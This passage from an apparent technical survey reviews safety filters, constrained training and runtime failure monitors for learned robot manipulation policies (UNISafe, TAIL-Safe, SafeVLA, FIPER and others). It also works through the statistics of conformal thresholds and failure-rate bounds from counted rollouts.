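They then simulated an arm that had to lift a block from between two others, which it could touch, push and tilt but not topple. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they did not lie flat until step 28. Over 50 runs, a policy trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked a block over in 36%. The filter reduced this to 20%, and every run finished. An alternative filter estimated the probability of a violation and intervened when this exceeded a threshold. With the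 threshold at 0.1, a block toppled in 28% of runs. At 0.05, a block toppled in 22%, but 70% of runs did not finish.

The hardware test used an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random motion, 150 of lifting the bag safely and 150 of spilling it, and Nakamura and colleagues labelled the failures by hand. They trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. The filter reduced this to four runs, three of which lost a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not seem to interfere needlessly.

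### Hazards that the model has not seen

The main objection to a learned limit is that it can be wrong in out-of-distribution states, where the robot most needs it. In the sweets experiment, the same filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and have contents of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but that the prediction of how they would move was wrong.

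Errors can also make a filter too cautious. When the training data for the simulated car contained no right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in every state that required a right turn.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can make an unsafe action appear safe. They trained the model on recordings in which a car never entered a forbidden rectangle. When asked to simulate the car driving in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A value computed from such predictions wrongly classifies driving into the rectangle as harmless.

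Their remedy, UNISafe, counts high model uncertainty as a failure in its own right. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The uncertainty u measures their disagreement after subtracting the randomness that each network expects anyway. The margin becomes

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the model predicts a failure or if u exceeds ε. Because the reachability recursion uses this margin, the filter avoids states from which the robot would inevitably end up in unfamiliar territory, as well as unfamiliar states themselves.

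Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from past data. They compute one uncertainty score for each of N recorded trajectories that the model was not trained on, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and set ε to the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. For 99 trajectories and α = 5%, ε is the 95th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding ε. This limits false alarms on familiar motion, but calibration on familiar data cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar hazards the filter will catch.

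In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per method.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out expected randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

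Counting uncertainty as failure cut the failure rate by a third compared with the filter that covered only known failures. Most of the avoided failures became unfinished runs, and the filter intervened about five times as often. The kind of uncertainty matters, because a filter that also reacts to ordinary randomness (last row) is hardly safer, and it completes fewer tasks than no filter at all.

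In a separate test with the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 above its calibrated value reduced the share of unsafe states the filter detected from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, with 720 training recordings that included 90 collapses. When they replayed 50 motions that had brought the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without the uncertainty term.

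This only partly answers the objection. One run in five still failed in simulation, and Seo and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong about a familiar situation without any sign of uncertainty. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected enters the scene. If a hand appears and the training data contained no hands, every available action may lead to an unfamiliar state. The fallback action then comes from the same model, and there is no reason to expect it to be the right response. Stopping would be a simpler choice for an arm on a table.

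### Scoring what one policy will do

V describes what the best possible controller could still achieve. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, learn a score for one particular policy π instead, which removes the need for a world model:

Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) },

where s′ is the next state and h is a margin for the present moment. Recorded runs that ended well or badly are enough to train Q.

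The margin h combines how well the camera sees the target object, how closely the image resembles the demonstrations, and how near the gripper is to a good grasp. The importance of each measure changes during the task, since the gripper hides the object as it closes, so a small network sets the weights according to the state. With equal weights, the score classified none of 152 safe trajectories as safe.

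To collect failures without risk, Ahmed and Begum rebuild the scene from 100 photographs by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. The reconstruction takes about 20 minutes. They then run the policy in it about 500 times per task while moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise to the actions. About 40% of these runs fail.

On the robot, TAIL-Safe does not change the policy's action while Q is positive. When Q turns negative, it shifts the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction in which Q rises fastest. This requires Q to have a slope, so training shapes it like a hill that peaks at the demonstrated actions. A barrier-type classifier of the same size detected unsafe states nearly as well, but its output was almost flat across 97.4% of the unsafe region, and following its slope produced a safe action only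 6.9% of the time. Ahmed and Begum seem to have used their own score to judge what was safe, which would favour their method.

A flow-matching policy was tested on picking up a sweet and on moving an object to a bowl, with the objects in different positions from those in the demonstrations.

| Task | Runs per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, simulated | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
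| Pick and place, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Picking, real arm | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Pick and place, real arm | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

The figures are inconsistent, because 25.0% of 50 runs would be 12.5 runs. The improvement is too large for such an error to explain, but even with 50 successes in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

The results hold only for displacements like those in the reconstruction. The score becomes unreliable beyond 5 cm or 30 degrees. The reconstruction also does not simulate contact, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

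In TAIL-Safe, "safe" means that the policy is on course to complete its task, which is closer to reliability than to safety as defined at the start. None of the three measures includes the distance to a person, so the score could stay positive with a hand between the gripper and the sweet, unless the hand made the image look unfamiliar enough.

Ahmed and Begum also tested disagreement as a warning sign. They trained five copies of the policy from different random starting points and measured how much their actions differed. This measure scored 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. The result shows that networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, but it does not refute UNISafe, which compares predictions of what will happen rather than choices of action.

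### Rules stated in words

The examples so far teach a limit through recordings of failures, but a person can state the rule about the cup and the laptop in a sentence. Brunke and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, get such rules from a large language model. Their system builds a labeled three-dimensional map of the objects in the scene and asks the language model which combinations of objects are dangerous. The answers can cover where the held object may go, how it may tilt and how cautiously the arm should move. The system turns them into barrier conditions, which a safety filter enforces together with the usual collision constraints. They demonstrated the system with a person steering the arm remotely and with diffusion policies in a real kitchen.

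Once the system has identified the objects, it can express the rule about the laptop as simple geometry. The filter can enclose the laptop in a circle on the table and use the barrier function for a round obstacle, with the cup's horizontal position in place of the robot's. The condition applies at any height above the laptop, whereas an ordinary collision constraint would let the cup pass 30 cm above the keyboard. It applies only while the gripper holds something that can spill.

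The filter's proof covers only the rules the filter is given. If the language model misses a hazard, the filter enforces no limit for it, and if the vision system labels the laptop as a tray, the filter may let the cup pass over the laptop. Agarwal's filter for moving hazards occasionally protected the wrong object for a similar reason.

### Restricting a policy's choice of actions

A policy that outputs actions as tokens assigns a probability to every possible token before each choice, and a rule can be applied to these probabilities. *SafeDec*, a 2026 conference poster by Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, uses such a rule for robots that navigate indoors.

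SafeDec checks a robot's candidate actions against a safety rule. An engineer writes the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time such as "always stay out of this area". Each formula has a numerical score ρ, which is positive if the rule holds and grows with the margin by which it holds. For each candidate action, SafeDec predicts the robot's next states with a simple motion model and computes ρ.

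The hard version gives every action that breaks the rule a probability of zero and samples from the rest. The soft version, which Kapoor and colleagues call robust, reweights the actions by ρ. Suppose the policy gives these probabilities, and let the soft version multiply each by e^(5ρ), one possible choice of weighting:

| Action | Policy's probability | ρ | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
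| Forward | 70% | −0.1 | 0% | 29% |
| Left | 20% | 0.3 | 67% | 60% |
| Right | 10% | 0.1 | 33% | 11% |

The soft version makes the forbidden action less likely but still possible, which helps when the robot can reach its goal only by slightly breaking the rule.

Kapoor and colleagues tested three navigation policies in 200 simulated homes. The hard version satisfied the rule in every run, and so did a conventional filter that rejects unsafe actions after the policy has chosen them. The hard version completed 0.5 to 3 percentage points more tasks than the filter, a difference of one to six homes, so the advantage may be partly chance. The soft version's success rate was within 0.5 to 6.5 points of the original policy's, but it broke the rule in some runs.

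The hard version can be no more reliable than the simple motion model, though Kapoor and colleagues report that satisfaction stayed high when they added noise to the motion. The method also needs a list of candidate actions with probabilities. π0 and diffusion policies generate continuous values, so an engineer would have to constrain their sampling process instead.

### Training with a limit on average cost

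Retraining can reduce the number of unsafe actions that a filter has to stop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, do this for vision-language-action models with constrained reinforcement learning. The policy earns a reward R for completing tasks and pays a cost of 1 for each violation of a safety rule. The aim is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected total cost C_i of each type of violation below a limit b_i:

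maximise E[R] subject to E[C_i] ≤ b_i for every i.

The algorithm attaches a weight λ_i to each limit and trains the policy to maximize E[R] − Σ λ_i E[C_i]. While a cost is above its limit, λ_i rises, which increases the penalty for violations. Once the cost is below the limit, λ_i falls and the task reward counts for relatively more. With a fixed penalty, the engineer would have to guess the right weight in advance.

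The training scenes come from a collection of 150,000 simulated homes. Zhang and colleagues placed hazards in them, including narrow corners, fragile objects close together, a knife balanced on an edge, and a hot stove. They also counted collisions with obstacles the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier reinforcement learning method without safety limits, and with a version of FLaRe that adds fixed penalties to the reward.

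| Method | Finding an object: success, cost | Picking it up: success, cost | Both: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalties | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell from 62.8 to 10.3, which matches the 83.58% reduction that Zhang and colleagues report, and success did not decline. In the longest task, however, the robot still incurred an average cost of about eight per run.

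A limit on the expected cost allows rare but severe failures. If the limit is 1, a policy can meet it while causing 100 violations in one run out of 100 and none in the others. Nothing checks the limit while the robot is moving, either. *VLSA* calls safety a soft objective in this kind of training because the robot's behaviour still depends on what the model outputs.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the running total of safety costs with a reachability value learned from camera images. Training maximises task reward where this value indicates that failure is still avoidable. Near the limit, it trains only recovery, so the policy never trades task reward against safety. A vision-language model grades the safety of images against a written rubric, so people don't have to label costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports 57% less cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher. *SafeDojo*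 (2026) uses a video world model to predict the cost of an action before the robot takes it. Both methods train towards a lower cost but don't enforce a limit at run time.

Run-time limits can add to the benefit of retraining. Kapoor and colleagues applied SafeDec to policies already trained with safe reinforcement learning, and report a further substantial reduction in safety cost.

### Building the correction into a diffusion model

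The usual reinforcement learning methods are awkward to apply to a diffusion policy because the probability of a complete motion is hard to calculate. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gradient of a cost function, as guidance does. Guidance needs the positions of objects at every denoising step while the robot is working, but PACT uses them only in training, where it trains the network to produce the corrected motion from its ordinary inputs.

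Let μ(a) be the probability that the original policy assigns to a motion a, and let c(a) be its safety cost. The target is

π(a) ∝ μ(a) e^(−λ c(a)).

If the original policy chooses a motion with cost 0 and one with cost 1 equally often, the unsafe motion's share falls from 50% to about 12% with λ = 2 and about 0.7% with λ = 5, but it never reaches zero. The target also keeps the original policy's preferences between motions with the same cost, which is how PACT tries to preserve skill without demonstrations or task rewards.

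In each round of training, the policy carries out the tasks in simulation, and the algorithm computes the noise prediction that would also lower the cost of the resulting motions. The network then learns to make that prediction. Each round raises λ a little. When Wu and colleagues applied the full strength at once, the policy drifted into states it had never encountered and could no longer do the task.

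The experiments tested four policies on seven simulated two-armed tasks, such as pouring water and stacking blocks. The safety costs covered poking an object with the gripper, poor alignment and wrong rotation. A run counted as safe only if it met all the safety conditions.

| Policy | Success before | Success after | Safe runs before | Safe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
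| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

The average share of unsafe runs across the four policies fell from about 64% to 43%, a reduction of roughly a third (31.0% according to the abstract). Success probably improved because a gripper that pokes a bottle or misses its alignment also tends to fail the task.

Between 35% and 59% of runs were still unsafe after training. In block stacking, π0.5 succeeded in 92% of runs but was safe in only 30%, so at least 62% of its runs completed the task unsafely. Wu and colleagues report gains of about 36% in both safety and task progress on a real robot across four tasks, including moving an egg and fitting a heat sink to a graphics card.

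The costs describe geometry and motion but not force, and perception errors during real-world training can carry over into the policy. Wu and colleagues say their method reduces risk but does not formally guarantee safety. The retrained policy also has no separate check at run time, so nothing stops it from returning to an unsafe motion in a scene unlike those it was trained on.

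## Detecting failure while the robot is running

The braking filter PACS kept a real arm within its safety condition in all 120 rollouts, but in about 24 of them the arm did not complete its task. A filter enforces only the conditions that an engineer has written down, and an arm that closes its gripper without grasping anything breaks none of them. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows simulated examples of such failures. In one, the arm fails to grasp a can of soup and stops moving. In another, it puts down a mug and drifts away without closing the microwave.

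Some of these failures become hazards later, for example when a badly gripped glass falls. A runtime monitor is meant to detect them before that happens. Each time the policy makes a decision, the monitor computes a score from the policy's inputs, outputs or internal values, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. It does not change the policy's actions, unlike the learned filters that adjust unsafe ones.

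A monitor can miss a failed run or raise a false alarm in a successful one. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 50%. Timing needs a separate measure, because a monitor that reported the outcome only after the run ended would score 100% but be too late to prevent a failure.

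### Successive plans that disagree

Sentinel, a monitor in Agia's dissertation, looks for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress, and needs no recordings of failures. It checks for inconsistency using the overlap between action chunks. If a policy outputs 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before the next chunk arrives, the last eight actions of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same time steps. Sentinel samples many chunks at each decision and compares the old set with the new one over these shared steps.

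The comparison uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form it is

D = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are samples from the old set, y and y′ are samples from the new set, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical actions down to 0 for distant ones. If the two sets match, D is 0. If each is a tight cluster and the clusters lie far apart, D is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Sentinel adds up the values over the run.

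A stuck policy can propose the same useless chunk every time, which keeps D near 0. Sentinel therefore also sends camera images to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing.

The disagreement score D can rise even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose half of the sampled chunks pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Once the robot moves left, all new samples go left. The similarity is 0.5 within the old set, 1 within the new set, and 0.5 between the two, so D is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Römer and colleagues found this weakness in tasks with several valid solutions. In one, where an arm pushes blocks into boxes of the same colour, the score detected only 9% of failures.

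Failed runs usually continue until the time limit, so their totals over the whole run are large partly because the runs are long. Römer and colleagues found that such totals can increase accuracy but greatly delay the alarm.

### Observations unlike those of successful runs

FAIL-Detect, published in 2025, scores the policy's inputs using a flow-matching model trained only on successful runs. The policy's image encoder compresses the camera images into an array of numbers called an embedding, and the model learns from these embeddings. While the robot works, FAIL-Detect follows the flow backwards from the current embedding to the noise array Z that would have produced it. The score is |Z|², the sum of the squared entries of Z.

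A familiar embedding maps back to ordinary noise, so if it has 64 entries, its score is about 64 and rarely above 95. An unfamiliar embedding usually maps to an array further from zero, which gives it a higher score.

FAIL-Detect scores each moment separately, so one odd image can set off an alarm. When Römer and colleagues used scores from single decisions, the monitors flagged most successful runs. Summing scores over recent decisions helped, but it did not solve the more basic problem that an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. For example, a policy may work well on a tablecloth it has never encountered.

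### FIPER: two signals that must coincide

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both recent observations have been unfamiliar and the proposed actions have been scattered.

For the observations it uses random network distillation. One neural network has random weights that never change. A slightly larger one learns to reproduce its outputs on embeddings from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs for the current observation O:

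s = |f(O) − g(O)|,

with g for the fixed network and f for the trained one. The trained network has learned to match g only where it had data, so the distance tends to grow in unfamiliar situations. A version that worked on raw images did much worse. The policy's encoder has learned to discard details that do not affect its actions, and a monitor that skips it reacts to those details.

FIPER measures how scattered the actions are across a batch of sampled chunks, between 30 and 256 in the experiments. Variance would be a misleading measure, as the obstacle example shows. If half of the samples end at y = −1 and half at y = 1, the variance is 1. If they spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance is only about 0.33, even though many of them head into the obstacle.

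FIPER therefore divides space into cells and computes the entropy

E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples that fall in cell c. Two tight groups give 1 bit, whatever their distance, while an even spread over eight cells gives 3 bits. FIPER applies this to the planned gripper positions, one future time step at a time, and adds the results over the chunk. A single histogram for the entire chunk would need far more samples than a graphics card can produce in time.

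Each score then goes into a sum over recent decisions, because policies often cope with one strange image or one moment of hesitation. Let η_O and η_A be the sums for observations and actions, and γ_O and γ_A their thresholds. FIPER raises an alarm when

η_O > γ_O and η_A > γ_A.

If either sum alone were enough to flag a run, and the thresholds were set conservatively, the monitor would detect 98% of failures but also flag 82% of successful runs.

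The best-performing versions summed over 25 and 50 decisions. In three of the five test tasks, the average run lasted fewer than 50 decisions, so the 50-decision sum covered roughly the whole run.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction, which UNISafe uses for its uncertainty limit, can also set a monitor's threshold from successful runs alone. Suppose an engineer has recorded 50 and wants a false alarm in at most 10% of future successful runs. For each recorded run, she notes the highest score that the monitor reached at any moment. She sorts the 50 values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

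(50 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 45.9, rounded up to 46.

The threshold is the 46th smallest value. If the next successful run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, and the chance of that is 5/51, or 9.8%. This result doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. Because the calculation uses each run's highest score, the 9.8% applies to the whole run, not to a single moment.

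The number of recorded runs limits how low a target an engineer can guarantee. With ten runs, the formula for a 10% target selects the tenth value, which is the largest. A 5% target would require an eleventh value, so no finite threshold can guarantee it. The lowest possible target is 1/11 (about 9.1%) with ten runs and 1/51 (about 2%) with 50.

The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineer might have recorded. For any one set, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from the average by about four percentage points, so a monitor built for 10% may well have a rate of 6% or 14%.

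FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. This preserves the guarantee, because both scores cannot do so together more often than either does alone. If one score were enough to raise an alarm, two thresholds each set for a 10% false alarm rate could produce false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so it does not limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. Even a score unrelated to failure would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds when the conditions of the runs change, for example when someone moves the lamp or replaces the blocks, which is when a policy is most likely to fail.

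Römer and colleagues tried two other kinds of threshold that change during the run, which makes sense because scores are often lowest at the start. One is a band around the average score, wide enough to contain most recorded runs from beginning to end, and it keeps the guarantee. The other sets a separate limit for each moment. It is lower and reacts sooner, but has no guarantee for the run as a whole.

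### What the monitors detected

Römer and colleagues tested the monitors on three simulated tasks, with 1,500 test runs in total, and two physical-robot tasks, with 20 runs each. The simulated tasks were pushing blocks into matching boxes, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. In the physical tasks, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. The tests included changed block sizes, target positions and starting positions to provoke failures.

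The table gives averages over the five tasks. The alarm time is a share of the longest permitted run and covers only the failures the monitor detected.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's disagreement score | 52% | 17% | 68% | 42% |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 55% | 16% | 69% | 35% |
| FIPER, observations only | 89% | 55% | 67% | 18% |
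| FIPER, actions only | 92% | 44% | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER, limit for each moment | 92% | 35% | 78% | 30% |
| FIPER, guaranteed band | 72% | 16% | 78% | 47% |

FIPER's headline result is that it detects 92% of failures, but it also raises false alarms in about a third of successful runs, and its threshold has no guarantee. The last row compares it more fairly with the other two monitors, because all three have about the same false-alarm rate. There, FIPER detects 72% of failures, against 52% and 55% for the others, but it raises the alarm later than both.

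Even with the guaranteed band, Römer and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 16%, about three times the average target of 5.5%. Both figures are averages over targets from 1% to 10%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the changed scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. They also trained the observation score on the same runs used to set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate runs. A network tends to score its own training data as unusually familiar, which can make the threshold too low. In the physical tasks, ten recorded runs were too few for any target below 9.1%.

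The figures probably overstate how well all the monitors perform, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's sum length and threshold type by what worked best on these same tasks. They also left out half of Sentinel, the vision-language model that checks for progress, on the grounds that such models react only once an error is visible.

### Reading the policy's internal values

FIPER and Sentinel sample many chunks for every one that the robot carries out, which takes a lot of compute with a large vision-language-action model. A probe avoids this extra sampling by using a small network to estimate the risk of failure from the hidden state, the array of numbers that the policy has to compute anyway just before its output.

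SAFE, a probe published in 2025, is trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. It treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure. If an arm grasps a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, most of the run was normal, but SAFE learns to associate that motion with failure.

Park and colleagues address this with a training rule that also uses only one label per run. It compares the highest score s in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

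loss = max(0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful).

Suppose a failed run has the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. With a margin m of 1, the loss is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training pushes the two runs' highest scores further apart. The loss does not constrain the early scores in the failed run.

A second term finds the steepest rise in the failed run's score, here from 0.2 to 0.8, and treats it as the start of the failure. The average score after this point has to exceed the average before it by at least 0.5. Here the averages are 0.85 and 0.13, so the term is already satisfied. A recurrent network computes the score from earlier moments as well as the current one. Without that memory, balanced accuracy fell from 84% to 77% for one policy and from 89% to 74% for another.

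Park and colleagues compared the probe with a vision-language model that judged the camera images directly, as Sentinel's second part does. The probe takes about 0.001 seconds per step, while the model took 2.3 seconds. The probe's balanced accuracy was 84%, against 71% for the model. Their rule counted a run as a failure if the model flagged even one frame, which makes false alarms likely, so a more forgiving rule might have improved the model's accuracy, though not its speed.

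### New tasks

A monitor for a general-purpose policy has to work on tasks for which nobody has recorded failures. Park and colleagues trained each monitor on some tasks and tested it on both those and new ones. The table shows balanced accuracy on familiar and new tasks, averaged over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: familiar, new | π0: familiar, new | π0.5: familiar, new |
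|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's score | 66%, 55% | 79%, 68% | 62%, 67% |
| Sentinel's disagreement score | 67%, 62% | 62%, 49% | 62%, 59% |
| FIPER, actions only | 61%, 60% | 67%, 61% | 60%, 59% |
| SAFE | 82%, 78% | 87%, 80% | 79%, 64% |
| Probe by Park and colleagues | 85%, 83% | 89%, 89% | 86%, 71% |

The probe by Park and colleagues had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons. SAFE came second except on the new tasks with π0.5, where FAIL-Detect's score was slightly more accurate. Part of the lead over Sentinel and FIPER may come from the training data, because neither learned from failed runs, while both probes and this version of FAIL-Detect's score did. Park and colleagues also gave the sampling methods only ten chunks per decision, fewer than in the tests of FIPER, and left out FIPER's observation score.

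With two of the policies, the new probe did almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, but it dropped 14 percentage points with π0.5, which was tested on a different benchmark. On a physical arm with π0.5, its balanced accuracy on new tasks was 91% in one group and 97% in another, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. On the familiar tasks in the first group, SAFE was slightly better, with 99% against 97%.

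### Changed scenes and instructions

When the scene changes, the hidden states differ from those in the probe's training data, so its risk estimate may be wrong. Successful runs may also produce scores that the recorded runs never reached, so the threshold no longer fits. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured both effects and tried to correct them with SAFECAST, an extension of SAFE.

SAFECAST adds contrast sets, which are runs with a small change that leaves the goal the same, such as an extra object on the table or the instruction "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl" instead of "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl". The policy attempts the task again, and the researchers record whether it succeeds. These runs go into both the probe's training data and the data used to set the threshold. In simulation, a filter rejects training runs nearly identical to ones already collected.

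The tests used stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of failures detected. The figures are averages over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%.

| Policy and setting | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
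| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The second column gives the score of a monitor that always raises an alarm, and it shows that some of the other scores mean little. For such a monitor, R is 1 and P is the share of runs that fail, so a score of 0.73 means that about 58% of π0's runs on the real arm failed. SAFE scored much worse than this monitor on those runs, and SAFECAST closed less than half of the gap. With π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, SAFECAST scored better than the monitor, but only by 0.04.

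The averages also include false-alarm targets too high for practical use. At a 10% target, SAFE's F1 score for π0 on the real arm was 0.17, which corresponds to detecting roughly one failure in ten. SAFECAST raised the score to 0.30.

On the real arm, most of the improvement came from adding contrast sets to the training data. Adding them only there gave F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.81, at least as good as the full method, while adding them only to the threshold data gave 0.45 and 0.75. For π0, a probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set on real contrast runs, scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on real runs alone. Training in simulation could therefore save a laboratory a good deal of work collecting real runs.

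More varied contrast sets did not always improve the probe. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes such as lighting and table texture, the probe generally did worse than with only extra objects and reworded instructions. In simulation, combining visual and language changes gave the best F1 scores, but for π0, visual changes alone separated successes from failures better on another measure.

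SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee. The guarantee would hold if future runs came from the same mixture as the contrast sets, but the researchers can only guess at that mixture. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that detection may still get worse when the robot meets a change that the mixture doesn't include.

### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot responds to it. The simplest response is to stop, and an arm beside a person should do so using a motion that a filter has already verified. Stopping can still do damage if the arm is pouring water, and a walking robot or a car may have no safe place to stop.

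The arm can also retreat along the path it just covered. That path was free a moment earlier, but a person's hand may have moved into it, so the filter has to check the retreat like any other motion. Alternatively, the robot can switch to a different controller, such as a classical planner that returns the arm to a resting position. This helps only if the second controller can handle the situation the policy has created.

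Asking a person for help is the most flexible response, but false alarms waste that person's time. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail, and the monitor has the same detection and false alarm rates as FIPER with the guaranteed band. It raises an alarm in about 14 of the failed runs and about 13 of the 80 successful ones, so about half of the alarms are false. If the policy improves until only two runs in 100 fail, the same monitor still raises about 17 alarms, of which only one or two are justified. Operators are likely to pay less attention to alarms after answering many false ones.

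Römer and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold based on the consequences of each kind of error. In surgical assistance, an early warning may justify many false alarms. In a warehouse, a misplaced parcel is rarely dangerous, and a person has to check every alarm.

There is little direct evidence that any of these responses helps. The detection results above compare alarms with the final outcomes of runs that the monitor did not interrupt. Rajaprakash and colleagues leave human intervention to future work. A supervisor would stop the robot, correct its actions or steer it through a difficult moment, and the corrections would become new training data. The closest evidence is from the benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where pausing helped most policies, but the pause was triggered by the disturbance rather than by a monitor.

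The published alarm times do not establish that a warning comes early enough either. FIPER raised its alarms, on average, 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. But a failed run in these tests is usually one that did not finish in time, so it continues long after the robot has made its mistake. In the pretzel task, FIPER raised its alarm after about 23 of 70 decisions on average, which does not show whether the rope was already in the wrong place by then.

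Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, watch videos of failed runs and mark the moment each failure began. Their probe raised its alarm near that moment. In one example, the probe's score rises when a book starts to slip from the gripper and peaks when the robot drops it. A book dropped from 10 cm above the table lands in 0.14 seconds. A policy that produces five chunks a second would not finish its next chunk in that time, and no operator could react.

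Failures that develop slowly leave more time to respond. An arm that has missed its grasp three times, or has drifted away from an open microwave, can wait for help without making things worse. Sudden contact forces, like those in the simulations of Fan and colleagues, leave almost no time for a monitor that adds up 25 decisions at five per second, because its window covers five seconds.

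## Measuring reliability before deployment

Failures that happen too fast for a monitor to catch have to be rare from the start. An engineer can estimate their rate by running the robot many times and counting failures, but the count is weaker evidence than one might expect.

### What a number of trials can prove

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each rollout, and the rollouts are independent. The chance of n rollouts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows, set this chance to 5%. For 30 rollouts,

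(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

An engineer who sees no failures in 30 rollouts can claim, with 95% confidence, that the policy's failure rate is at most 9.5%, because a policy with a higher rate would complete all 30 without a failure less than 5% of the time. She cannot claim a rate of at most 1% with the same confidence, because a policy that fails in 1% of rollouts would still complete 30 without a failure 74% of the time.

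| Rollouts without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a large number n of rollouts produces no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three. The braking filter PACS had no violations in 120 rollouts, which supports only the claim that its violation rate is at most 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The stronger claim for the filter therefore depends on its proof.

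If some rollouts fail, the same reasoning gives a higher limit, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound. With one failure in 30 rollouts, the failure rate could be as high as 15%.

### Three million hours

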